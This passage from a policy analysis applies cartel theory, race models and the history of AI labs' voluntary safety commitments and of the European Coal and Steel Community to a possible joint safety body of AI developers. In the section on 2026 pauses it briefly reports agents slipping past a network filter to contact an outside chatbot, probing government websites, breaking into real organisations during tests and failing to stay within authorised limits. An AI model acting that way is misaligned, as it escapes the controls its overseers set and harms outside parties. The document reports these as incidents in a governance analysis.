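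A member that has fallen behind gains less from a rule that preserves the current ranking. If compliance is worth only 2 to it rather than 3, the right side of the condition rises to 0.75, and at δ = 0.72 the member would break the agreement even if the others noticed within a quarter. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports the same tendency. A dominant member can hold an agreement together by punishing smaller ones, but Levenstein and Suslow note that the others may be unable to punish it.

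An outsider that takes customers from the members makes compliance worth less to all of them at once, so R falls towards P. The table shows the longest tolerable lag in each of these cases.

| Case | Right side of the condition | Lag at δ = 0.9 | Lag at δ = 0.72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example (R = 3, T = 5, P = 1) | 0.50 | 6 quarters | 2 quarters |
| Breach also improves the chance of a prize (T = 7) | 0.67 | 3 quarters | 1 quarter |
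| Outsiders take some business (R = 2.5) | 0.63 | 4 quarters | 1 quarter |
| Outsiders take more, or the member is behind (R = 2) | 0.75 | 2 quarters | Less than 1 quarter |

If outsiders took so much that R fell to P, members would have nothing to lose by ending the agreement, and faster detection would hardly help.

Something similar happened in the market for vitamin B6. Chinese producers outside the cartel increased their share of the world market from 3% in 1991 to 48% in 1993, and in 1994 the cartel's members gave up. The French company Rhône-Poulenc belonged to two other cartels. One fixed the price of methionine, a feed additive, but it no longer had much effect on prices because Monsanto had refused to join and was expanding. The other covered methylglucamine, and its two members controlled the entire market. When Rhône-Poulenc needed leniency from the authorities, it confessed to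 the methionine cartel but kept quiet about the methylglucamine cartel, which was still profitable.

American labs and policymakers worry about this kind of outsider when they say that slowing down would let China take the lead. Axios reported that openly downloadable Chinese models are closing the gap. Admitting more members would leave fewer outsiders but bring back the difficulties of a large group. The game theorist Reinhard Selten put the dividing line between small and large groups at five firms, and argued that staying outside becomes more attractive as the number of competitors grows. Levenstein and Suslow tested for such a threshold in their data and found no significant effect, so there is no good reason to treat five as a limit.

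### What ended cartels

Secret cheating seems to have ended fewer cartels than other causes have, although Stigler regarded it as the main threat to them. In Levenstein and Suslow's survey, cartels lasted about five years on average, but many broke up within a year and others survived for decades. New competitors and disputes over how to adapt the agreement did more damage than cheating. In a later sample of 81, cartels lasted 8.1 years on average, and competition authorities ended almost 80% of them. Cheating was the main cause of only six break-ups, although many cartels had some cheating throughout.

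These figures don't predict how long a safety body would last. Researchers mostly know about cartels that prosecutors caught, and very short-lived ones probably escaped notice, which would make the average too high. A cartel also makes its members money every month, whereas a safety rule costs them money now and benefits them later, if at all, by preventing accidents. On the other hand, developers that cooperate lawfully can meet openly and sign contracts, which price-fixers can't do.

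The disputes over adaptation are probably the most relevant part of this history, because a rule about testing AI models will need revision every time the models gain a new capability. At each revision, the members will have to agree again on who bears the burden. A joint body could easily fail in those negotiations even if no member broke the rule.

Research also suggests that patience helps hold cartels together, though the findings on interest rates differ. Levenstein and Suslow found that members close to bankruptcy were too impatient to keep a cartel going, but that market interest rates had no apparent effect. Their later study of more than 500 American cartels, *Price-Fixing Hits Home* (2015), found more break-ups when real interest rates were high. The finding about bankruptcy matters more for a joint body because it concerns the weakest member. Five well-funded developers may be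 patient enough to comply while the sixth needs an impressive release before its money runs out.

### Accidents that look like breaches

The compliance condition assumes that members eventually know whether someone has cheated, but often they will have only circumstantial evidence. If a member's model helps someone carry out a cyberattack, the member may have skipped its tests, or it may have done them all and been unlucky. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares the problem to a dice game. A player who expects to lose 15 rounds out of 50 may put 20 losses down to chance, but 400 losses in 1,000 rounds suggest that the die is unfair. Waiting for more evidence makes a false accusation less likely but lengthens the detection lag.

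Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, modeled firms that cannot see one another's output, only the market price, which falls when a firm overproduces but also when demand is weak. The firms agree on a trigger price. Whenever the market price drops below it, they all compete normally for a fixed period and then go back to cooperating. In equilibrium no firm ever cheats, and they all know that a low price means weak demand. They carry out this punishment anyway, because cheating would pay if they ignored low prices.

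In the testing example at δ = 0.9, if innocent accidents have a 5% chance of ending cooperation for good each quarter, the value of the agreement to an honest member falls from 30 to about 24. Shorter punishments would reduce this loss, but they would also deter defection less.

Green and Porter assume that the firms cannot single out a suspect, so they can only retaliate in a way that hurts everyone. A joint body with inspectors could find out what happened at one company before anyone retaliated. Cartels tried to do this too, and four in five of the sample of 81 exchanged information to monitor their members. Only 19% punished anyone, and Levenstein and Suslow found that those cartels were more likely to fall apart. A third agreed in advance how members would compensate one another when sales differed from the plan, and these cartels were less likely to fall apart. In the vitamin A cartel,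 for example, a member that sold well over its quota had to buy from those that had sold too little.

Punishment may not have caused the failures, since a cartel already in trouble has more reason to punish. Vitamin companies can compensate a rival by buying its surplus, but an AI developer cannot easily give back a two-month lead.

### A race with one winner

The repeated game suits rivals that expect to keep dealing with one another. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a single race that ends when one team builds the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works; if it fails, there is a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster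 at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When µ is large, capability decides the race and cutting corners gains little. When µ is 1, a team with no capability at all can draw level with the most capable one by dropping every precaution. For that case, the paper's formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 |
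|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 50% | 0% | 80% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 56% | 83% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 42% | 83% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, more teams and more enmity increase the risk, as one would expect. They were more surprised that knowledge does too. A team that learns it is weak takes more risk to compensate, and a leader that learns a rival is close behind drops precautions to stay ahead. The risk is always lowest when teams know nothing about their own or each other's capabilities. When there is less enmity, though, it can be safer for every team to know about all the others than for each to know only about itself.

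This is not a reason to avoid inspecting members for breaches. In the model, the dangerous knowledge is about capability, and the teams have no safety agreement that anyone could check. The theory of repeated games supports monitoring conduct. Overgaard and Møllgaard stress that fast, accurate information about what rivals have done makes coordination easier.

A joint body would want members to know that a rival had completed its thirty days of testing, but not how capable its model turned out to be. Some European cartels tried to separate information in a similar way by sending their sales and production figures to Fides, a company in Zurich that returned only combined totals. This would be harder in AI, because a test for dangerous abilities also measures capability. Even if rivals learned only that a model had failed such a test, they would learn something about how advanced it was.

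### When members would rather comply

Some shared commitments are assurance games, or stag hunts, rather than prisoner's dilemmas. Suppose that a developer that skips its tests while its rival complies earns 2 instead of 5, perhaps because it fears an accident or because customers prefer tested models. Complying would earn it 3, so it does better to comply as long as its rival does, and even a breach that stayed secret forever would leave it worse off. But if it expects its rival to skip the tests, it will skip them too, since it would then earn 1 by skipping and 0 by complying. Mutual compliance and mutual skipping are both stable, and what the developers expect of each other determines which one they get.

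With these payoffs, a developer should comply if it thinks its rival is at least 50% likely to comply. In a body of six members where one defector would spoil the result for everyone, it would need to be about 87% sure that each of the other five will comply. The main job of such a body is to reassure members that the others are complying, and published inspection results might achieve more than penalties.

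*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, shows how one situation can turn into the other. In its model, two states each decide whether to pause work on superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly everything, or to race for it. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but if it wins that way there is a 15% chance of catastrophe for both. The result depends on how large a lead one state has, how much the winner gains over the loser, how uncertain the technology is, and above all on how bad the states think a catastrophe would be, measured in units of the benefit of winning safely.

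In the model by Roussel and colleagues, each state's best choice depends on how bad it considers a catastrophe compared with how good it considers a safe win. Suppose two states are equal, the winner gets everything and there is little uncertainty about the technology. By the paper's formulas, both states race if this ratio is below about 1.6, which the paper calls Preemption. Between about 1.6 and 8.9, each state prefers to pause if it expects the other to pause, and otherwise races. This is the assurance game, which the paper calls Trust. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does, which the paper calls Safe Harmony. If the winner's advantage is only 70% as large, Trust begins at a ratio of about 0.8.

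The remaining world, Subversion, arises when one state is ahead. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both paused. It then pauses even on its own once it rates a catastrophe at about 1.4, while the laggard keeps racing until it rates one at about 3.6, because racing alone raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. In a column for The New Indian Express, Aditya Sinha applies this to the essay in which Amodei asks American companies to slow down while export controls keep advanced chips from China. Sinha argues that in the model a laggard stops when it fears catastrophe more, not when it has fewer chips. This matches the formulas, since a bigger gap makes the laggard less willing to stop. But a big enough gap also leaves the laggard with almost no chance of winning, so the leader could pause anyway with little risk of losing.

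Roussel and colleagues chose the 15% as a reasonable estimate after looking at several surveys with very different results, though Sinha also mistakenly calls it a survey median. The preprint by Roussel and colleagues has not been peer reviewed, and two of the team are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. The states in the model also choose only once, and Roussel and colleagues expect that more players would make a pause harder to sustain.

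Racing is probably more attractive to companies than to states. An AI developer's shareholders can lose their investment, but most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people. A company that considers only its own losses will therefore give much less weight to a catastrophe than a government would. Its executives may care about the harm to others for personal reasons, and liability law can make the company pay for some of that harm.

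Developers may not even want mutual restraint. In each round of the experimental race described earlier, two companies that both develop unsafely earn more than two that both develop safely, a structure known as Deadlock. Only the accumulated risk of losing everything can make mutual restraint the better choice. Over the whole race, two companies that always choose the unsafe option can each expect 68 before accounting for that risk, compared with 59 if both always choose the safe option. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* thus implies that both gain from restraint only if the accumulated risk is above about 13%.

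Public statements help rule out Deadlock but little else. When Altman says that pacing is in everyone's interest, he might be in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game, since players in both prefer mutual restraint to unrestrained competition. A developer's request for strict inspections doesn't show which game it is in either, because a developer tempted to cheat can still gain from a system that stops everyone from cheating.

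The best evidence of a prisoner's dilemma would be a developer cutting its tests when it was sure that its rivals were complying and that nobody could check its own conduct. Such evidence tends to come out late, through leaks, lawsuits or audits of old records. Precautions that a company takes alone are easier to see. Anthropic's six-week delay suggests that it will accept some disadvantage without any assurance from its rivals, but six weeks is too short to show what it would do if restraint meant losing the lead. Developers' records on their earlier promises are more informative.

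Members of a joint body may also be playing different games on different issues. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark that uses game theory to test AI systems, treats races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as stag hunts. The same division is a reasonable first guess for a joint body. No developer gains much by releasing a model that helps people make biological weapons, so members may keep a rule against it as long as they trust one another. A developer could gain a great deal by secretly exceeding a limit on the speed of AI progress, and trust alone would probably not stop it.

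## What AI developers did with earlier safety commitments

Since 2023 the leading developers have signed several sets of safety promises. How they treated those promises is only a rough guide to how they would treat a joint body's rules, but it is the best available. There are few cases, and most of what outsiders know comes from the companies themselves. No joint body could penalize a company for breaking a promise, so companies that did risked little more than bad publicity. The record contains delays, loosened promises and refusals to sign, but no proven hidden breach. However, there has been so little inspection that several companies might have cheated without anyone proving it.

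### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, sharing information about risks and reporting publicly on what the models can and cannot do. The companies also promised to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who stole them could run the model.

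*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all sixteen signatories on 30 yes-or-no questions drawn from the commitments, such as whether a company rewards outsiders who report flaws. The answers were based on what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored each of the 480 answers separately and agreed on about three-quarters of them, and the whole team settled the rest. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, while Apple scored lowest with 13%.

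The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17% and eleven scored zero. They averaged 34% on encouraging outsiders to report flaws, and only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing non-public information with the government. All sixteen published their models' capabilities, but companies have good reason to do that anyway because it helps sell the product.

Wang and colleagues' study is better evidence of what companies disclose than of what they do. A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company had kept a commitment, which doesn't prove a breach. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, describing defences in detail might help thieves, and some signatories hardly develop models. Scores can also be too high. Meta got credit for protecting children because it works with two child-protection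 organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten companies. Membership may have contributed to this gap, since the Forum publishes advice on carrying out such commitments. But its members were also among the earliest signatories, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. They also awarded one of the 30 points largely for Forum membership, though this could explain only about three percentage points of the gap.

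The Forum's own information-sharing agreement is even harder to assess. In February 2026 the Forum announced that its members had shared the kinds of information the agreement covers. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Forum did not say which companies had done so or what kinds of incidents they had reported.

### Late and missing safety frameworks

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen developers promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France in February 2025, a deadline that made this promise easy to check. A safety framework describes which risks a company would consider intolerable and what it would do if a model reached them. The signatories also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below their own thresholds (AGORA, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). Four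 more companies joined later.

Nine days after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported that most of the original sixteen had not fully kept the promise. Some had published nothing, and others something incomplete. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists frameworks from eleven of the twenty signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, but xAI's was only a draft.

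Few of the companies that missed the deadline published a framework later. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) counted twelve companies with a framework in May 2025, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) still counted twelve in December, by then including Nvidia. The eight signatories without a framework included all three Chinese ones, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes. In June 2026, almost sixteen months after the deadline, the Future of Life Institute still found no published framework from the French developer Mistral or the Chinese developer Zhipu (now Z.ai).

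After that long, Mistral was in open breach of a dated promise, and calling it a delay seems generous. The breach apparently had few consequences for Mistral, since five months later it signed the Paris call alongside six governments. When the institute gave Mistral a failing grade, the company told Axios that the index penalizes open models, whose users can build in the safety controls they need. That may be a fair complaint about the grade, but it doesn't explain why Mistral didn't publish the framework it had promised.

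Companies that did publish frameworks often promised little that anyone could check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them against 65 criteria. The scores were low, and the paper found the commitments so vague that outsiders would struggle to predict a company's decisions or tell whether it had kept its word.

Vague commitments may be defensible at first. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, compares them to the first version of a software product, which a company releases early and then improves. Rigorous risk management took decades to develop in other industries, and he doubts that AI developers will have that long. He suggests that critics judge a framework less by its rigor than by how often the company revises it and whether the company resolves the open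 questions. But the freedom to revise a framework easily also lets a company weaken it.

### Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most capable model yet, without the safety report that developers usually publish with a new model. *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) described this as an apparent violation of promises Google had made at the White House, to the G7 countries and in Seoul. Google replied that it had tested the model before release and that a report was coming. It published a six-page report three weeks after the release, which one AI governance expert called "meager", and a longer one in late June. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google of a breach of trust, according to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan,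 2025).

Google called the suggestion that it had reneged "inaccurate", Fortune reported. It has a defence on timing, because the Seoul commitments require companies to report on their models but set no date for doing so. Google had also released the model as a "preview" and promised a detailed report with the final version. But the public could already use the preview, so Google was reinterpreting its commitment, and a joint body should expect its members to do the same. The lawmakers asked Google to define deployment as the point at which a model becomes publicly accessible, which would make public previews count as deployment.

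The complaint about outside testing is stronger. In Seoul the companies promised to explain how, if at all, governments and other outsiders help to assess their models' risks. The campaign group PauseAI, which published the letter, argues that Google explicitly violated this promise by not stating whether governments had tested the model, even after reporters asked. In late April Google updated its report to mention outside testers but didn't name them. By the end of August its spokesperson had cited tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, though Google acknowledged that the institute received the model only after its release.

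Google could argue that the promise doesn't clearly require an explanation for each model. That reading is possible, but it would let a company promise transparency about government testing and then avoid questions about it for months. On balance, Google seems to have delayed its report and interpreted its promises very narrowly, rather than concealed a failure to test.

OpenAI published the safety report for its Deep Research tool weeks after the tool's release. It published none for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model". The claim was reasonable, since OpenAI's other models beat GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks and the Seoul commitments cover only frontier models, but OpenAI was deciding for itself whether its promise applied.

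### Declining to sign

Meta and xAI never made some of the commitments that their competitors made. The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models since August 2025. A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to show compliance until technical standards are ready. The Future of Life Institute lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral among the signatories. Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

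Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. xAI said it supported AI safety but that other parts of the code would harm innovation, and it called the copyright provisions overreach. Neither refusal was a defection, and Meta's freed it only from the code's procedures, since the company is still subject to the Act.

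Meta had signed the White House and Seoul commitments, and it later signed the White House Accord. The code is more demanding than any of these. For example, signatories must report a serious incident to the authorities within 2 to 15 days, depending on its severity. Meta's choices fit the suspicion that developers sign most readily when a promise is vague and has no legal consequences, though one company is weak evidence. If that suspicion is right, a joint body that makes its rules stricter may end up with fewer members.

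### Promises that depend on rivals

Some developers' safety frameworks take competitors' conduct into account. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework saying that it may adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had actually changed and announce the adjustment publicly. It also promised to check that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

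Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. Its earlier policy committed it to reduce the risks from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did, which meant pausing if it couldn't. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of what others do from what it recommends for the whole industry, which it will not commit to following alone. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer paused while others continued, it would lose its ability to do safety research, and the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

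Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He points out that Anthropic had always been able to revise its policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. He also concedes that people could easily have thought Anthropic was binding itself. On this account, Anthropic didn't break its policy, but the policy was a weaker promise than many people believed.

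The Seoul commitments are harder to reconcile with the change, since they contain no exception for what rivals do. They let companies' approaches "evolve" if the companies explain why in public, as Anthropic did. But they allow this because the science is still developing, while Anthropic's reason was competition. The change is therefore best described as an open loosening of its commitments. It is particularly informative because Anthropic had been among the strongest advocates of such commitments.

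The Future of Life Institute found that Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. That is a reason to discount the institute's grades, but Anthropic's own policy confirms that its pledge changed.

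A conditional promise can still be a good one. OpenAI's clause puts in writing something like the threat that sustains cooperation in a repeated game. But a developer that has promised nothing can trigger the clause by releasing a dangerous model. OpenAI may then lower its safeguards, and other developers with similar clauses could cite OpenAI to lower theirs. OpenAI must keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, but this allows very weak safeguards if the rival has almost none.

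Anthropic also said, in an essay published in June 2026, that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes this statement and Anthropic's explanation that pausing alone would mainly change who was in front. The paper also notes that in 2023 tens of thousands of people signed a letter asking all labs to pause for six months, and no lab did.

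Such an offer would make sense in an assurance game. The Future of Life Institute observes that OpenAI and the chief executive of Google DeepMind have also endorsed the idea of a pause, but no company has committed to go first and nobody has settled what would start or end a pause, or who would decide.

### Costly restraint in 2026

A few months later, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their work without waiting for anyone. On 7 August, less than three weeks after linking its agents to the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased Astra model had reached the "critical" level in its Preparedness Framework. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). It also paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned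 run on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

In September OpenAI paused again, this time stopping most training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) traced the pause to an agent that had got past a network filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead connected it to incidents that summer in which agents had probed US government websites. Days later, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model hadn't reliably stayed within what it was authorized to do.

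Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. It later reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments (simulated settings where models practise tasks) for several weeks.

These decisions, especially giving up a release while rivals remained free to ship, show that developers will sometimes accept a competitive disadvantage for safety. They are weaker evidence that commitments constrain developers, because most of them followed the company's own incidents or failed tests. A developer whose agents break into other companies' systems also has selfish reasons to stop, such as lawsuits, investigations and the risk that its own systems will be broken into next.

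The August pause on Astra is the best evidence that a written commitment mattered. OpenAI had defined the critical level in advance, and its framework requires safeguards at that level even during development. Without that commitment, OpenAI might have let the work continue, but it might also have stopped anyway because the break-in was so recent. Neither explanation fits Anthropic's later six-week delay well, since Amodei says that no incident prompted it and no agreement required it.

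OpenAI and Anthropic halted work in the summer and early autumn of 2026 because of problems with their own models, and each decided for itself when it was safe to resume. A clearer test of safety commitments would be a company that had no incident of its own but stopped because its commitments required it to, when stopping was expensive. An even harder test would be a company that stopped because a competitor's model had failed, as Alaga and Schuett's scheme would require.

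## What a narrow mandate makes easier and what it makes harder

The breadth of a joint body's mandate is a poor guide to its power. The White House commitments of 2023 ranged from testing to the protection of model weights, but nobody could penalize a company that ignored them. The European Coal and Steel Community, which six states founded in 1951, could directly tax and fine companies in the only two industries it covered.

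### The European Coal and Steel Community

The six states were France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. They gave the Community a nine-member executive, the High Authority, whose members could not take instructions from any government or hold any interest in a coal or steel business. CVCE's *Treaty establishing the European Coal and Steel Community* (1951), an English text from a Luxembourg archive, sets out the High Authority's powers.

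It raised its own money through a levy on coal and steel production of up to 1% of the products' average value. A higher rate needed the approval of two-thirds of the Council, in which each government had one minister. Its inspectors had the same rights as national tax officials. A firm that knowingly gave it false information risked a fine of up to 1% of annual turnover, and a firm that broke the pricing rules risked a fine of up to twice the value of the sales, or four times for a second offence. National authorities had to enforce these fines and could check only that the documents were authentic.

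No joint body of AI developers has powers like the High Authority's. A private body could not give itself most of them, because the High Authority relied on the courts and officials of six states.

The High Authority was much weaker against governments. If a government broke the treaty, the High Authority could record the failure and set a deadline, but it needed two-thirds of the Council before it could withhold money or let the other states retaliate. It also needed the Council's consent to limit production in a slump. In a shortage, however, if the Council could not agree on how to share out scarce coal, the High Authority could decide alone. Europe had been short of coal after the war, which may explain why the founders prepared better for a shortage than for a glut.

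The glut came at the end of the 1950s, when oil, gas and cheap American coal took customers from European mines. The High Authority spent months urging governments to cut production. According to Time, Belgium largely ignored its pleas to modernize mines and close marginal ones, and the French hinted that they might not obey production limits. In May 1959 the High Authority asked the Council to declare a "manifest crisis", which would have let it set a quota for each firm and fine those that exceeded it.

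France, Germany and Italy voted against the High Authority's plan, while Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg voted for it (Laybourn, 1959, *France, Germany and Italy categorically reject High Authority plan*, Le Monde). A tied proposal could pass only with the support of two states that each produced at least a fifth of the Community's coal and steel. Laybourn noted that the plan would have passed if only one of the two big coal producers, France and Germany, had opposed it. The French minister, who chaired the meeting, said the Council had taken no power from the High Authority and had only refused to let it carry out a plan that was too interventionist. He was right that the High Authority kept its powers under the treaty, but it still could not act.

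The mandate covered the crisis, since coal production was the Community's central business. The High Authority failed because it needed the consent of governments that expected to lose from the quotas. CVCE's *The ECSC in difficulties* reports that in the 1960s, when the same governments could not agree on steel tariffs, the High Authority told them to set a minimum of 9%, using a power that did not require their consent. France complained about the method.

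AI developers could easily repeat the mistake of 1951. They would do so if they let a joint body fine them for late accident reports but required a majority vote of members before it could halt releases. The body would look strong in ordinary times, but in an emergency the members with a model ready to release would have the most reason to vote against a halt.

### Why members might prefer a narrow body

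Members risk less when they join a body with few powers. The coal and steel treaty left the ownership of firms alone and left most trade policy to governments. Similarly, a developer that joins a body for testing standards has to let testers examine its models, but it keeps control of its prices, research plans and choice of customers. This makes membership easier to accept for a company like Meta, which distrusts the rivals writing the rules. A narrow mandate is less reassuring if it covers the pace of development, on which a developer's whole business may depend.

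A narrow mandate also makes overreach easier to recognize. Coal and steel firms could ask the Community's court to annul a decision that concerned them on the grounds that the High Authority lacked the power to make it or had abused its power. The court generally could not review the High Authority's economic judgement, so these cases depended on what the treaty allowed. If a testing body demanded a member's customer list, the other members would not need to be experts to see that it had gone too far, whereas a body responsible for "the safe development of AI" could defend almost any demand.

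A narrow body can also concentrate its expertise. Forty engineers who only test models for dangerous biological knowledge will probably do it better than forty who also deal with copyright and jobs. But most people with this expertise work for the members or used to. The founders of the Coal and Steel Community barred the High Authority's members from working in either industry for three years after they left. They also gave the Authority an advisory committee with equal numbers of producers, workers, and consumers and dealers.

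### What a narrow body misses

Members may shift their effort to whatever a narrow rule leaves out. In the SALT I interim agreement of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union froze their numbers of launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles. They could still add missiles on submarines and improve the weapons they had, so both continued to increase their nuclear capabilities. A rule that requires tests before public release leaves a similar gap. A developer could keep its best model for internal use and have it help build the next one, without ever being required to test it. The members could close the gap by extending the rule to internal use, but they would have to negotiate a wider mandate.

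Much of the competition that hurt European mines came from oil and gas, which the European Coal and Steel Community's treaty did not cover. From 1960 its High Authority called for a common energy market, but it had no means of creating one, as CVCE explains.

Members will also dispute where the mandate's boundary lies. Under a 1972 treaty on missile defence, the Soviet Union could build certain radars only on the periphery of its territory. The United States did not react when some were built as far as 400 kilometres from the border. The Soviet Union then built another at Krasnoyarsk, about 700 kilometres from the border. Chayes and Chayes report in *On Compliance* (1993) that some observers thought the earlier silence had encouraged the Soviet Union to build it. In AI, the boundary between testing models and controlling the pace of releases could be just as contentious. If developers release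 a model every two months and the body adopts a test that takes three, the test in effect slows releases, and a member could reasonably object that it had agreed only to testing.

Finally, members of a narrow body have little to trade. The quotas of 1959 would have helped Belgium, but the Council had nothing within coal policy to offer France in return. Belgium got aid for its mines only by threatening to close its coal market to the others. The ministers agreed to the aid the same evening, including an increase in support for unemployed miners from $2 million to $5 million.

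### Linking one matter to another

Belgium's threat made the others' access to its market depend on their help with its mines. This is issue linkage, which can also help members keep commitments they would otherwise break. In *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior*, Bernheim and Whinston (1990) studied it among firms that compete repeatedly in several markets and worked out when this contact makes collusion easier.

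Suppose a joint body deals with two matters. A member that cheats on matter A gains 2 but loses cooperation worth 1. If it cheats on matter B, it gains 1 but loses cooperation worth 3. These are present values, so they can be compared as in the compliance condition. If the members treat the two matters separately, each keeps its commitment on B but breaks the one on A, where the gain from cheating exceeds the loss.

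Now suppose the members agree that a breach of either commitment ends cooperation on both. A member that cheats on A will lose 4 in total, so it might as well cheat on B too, for a combined gain of 3. It would still be worse off by 1, so it keeps both commitments.

Linkage works here because the threat on B is stronger than it needs to be. A member that cheats on B loses 2 more than it gains, which is enough to cover the shortfall of 1 in the threat on A. Neubauer (1999) describes this as exporting spare enforcement power from one market to another, and notes that linkage has no effect when the firms and markets are identical. If both matters were like A, a member would gain 4 by cheating on both and lose only 2.

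A linked agreement can also fail as a whole. If the gain from cheating on A rose from 2 to 4, a member would gain 5 by cheating on both and lose 4, so the commitment on B would collapse too, even though it would have survived alone. Members could separate the two matters again if they saw this coming, but in AI the gains from cheating may change faster than members can renegotiate. Linkage also makes mistakes more harmful, since an honest developer wrongly found to have cheated on A loses 4 instead of 1.

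A body that deals only with testing can't punish a breach by withdrawing cooperation on another matter. One that also limits the pace of development could withdraw its safety certificate from any member that exceeded the limit, which would be a serious threat if customers and insurers insisted on the certificate. The body could also stop warning that member about attacks on AI models. But this would expose the member's users to harm, and the other members would probably lose its warnings in return, so they might not carry out the threat. They also couldn't safely link the limit to prices or customers, since firms that cooperate on those are colluding in the way Bernheim and Whinston described.

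Agreements with narrow mandates can still be linked. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, recommends dividing the climate problem into separate but linked agreements. He argues that tightening the Kyoto Protocol's emission limits would not be enough, because a treaty also has to get countries to join and comply. Trade restrictions might achieve this, but he warns that severe ones may lack credibility and legitimacy. AI developers could similarly have one agreement on testing and another on pace, each with its own experts, and make the benefits of one depend on compliance with the other.

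### Whether high compliance means success

If a joint body reports that all its members have kept every rule, the body may be working well, or the rules may have required almost nothing. Scholars of international treaties have argued for decades about how to tell the difference.

Chayes and Chayes take as a working assumption that states tend to keep their treaties and seldom break them deliberately, because they don't think anyone could measure this. They argue that governments comply because following a settled rule saves effort, because they mostly sign treaties that suit them, and because they feel bound by law. When governments fall short, it is often because the wording is ambiguous, they lack the money or skill, or the change takes time. In those cases, clearer rules and practical help will do more good than punishment.

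Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, answered this school of thought. They imagine a school board member who checks whether cuts to music budgets have done any harm by counting the mistakes at concerts in her district and in a rival district that made no cuts. She finds about the same small number in both, although her orchestras have lost 75% of their rehearsals. But her orchestras may have switched from Mahler to easier pieces. States can also choose what they commit to, so a good compliance record may only mean that they signed treaties that were easy to keep.

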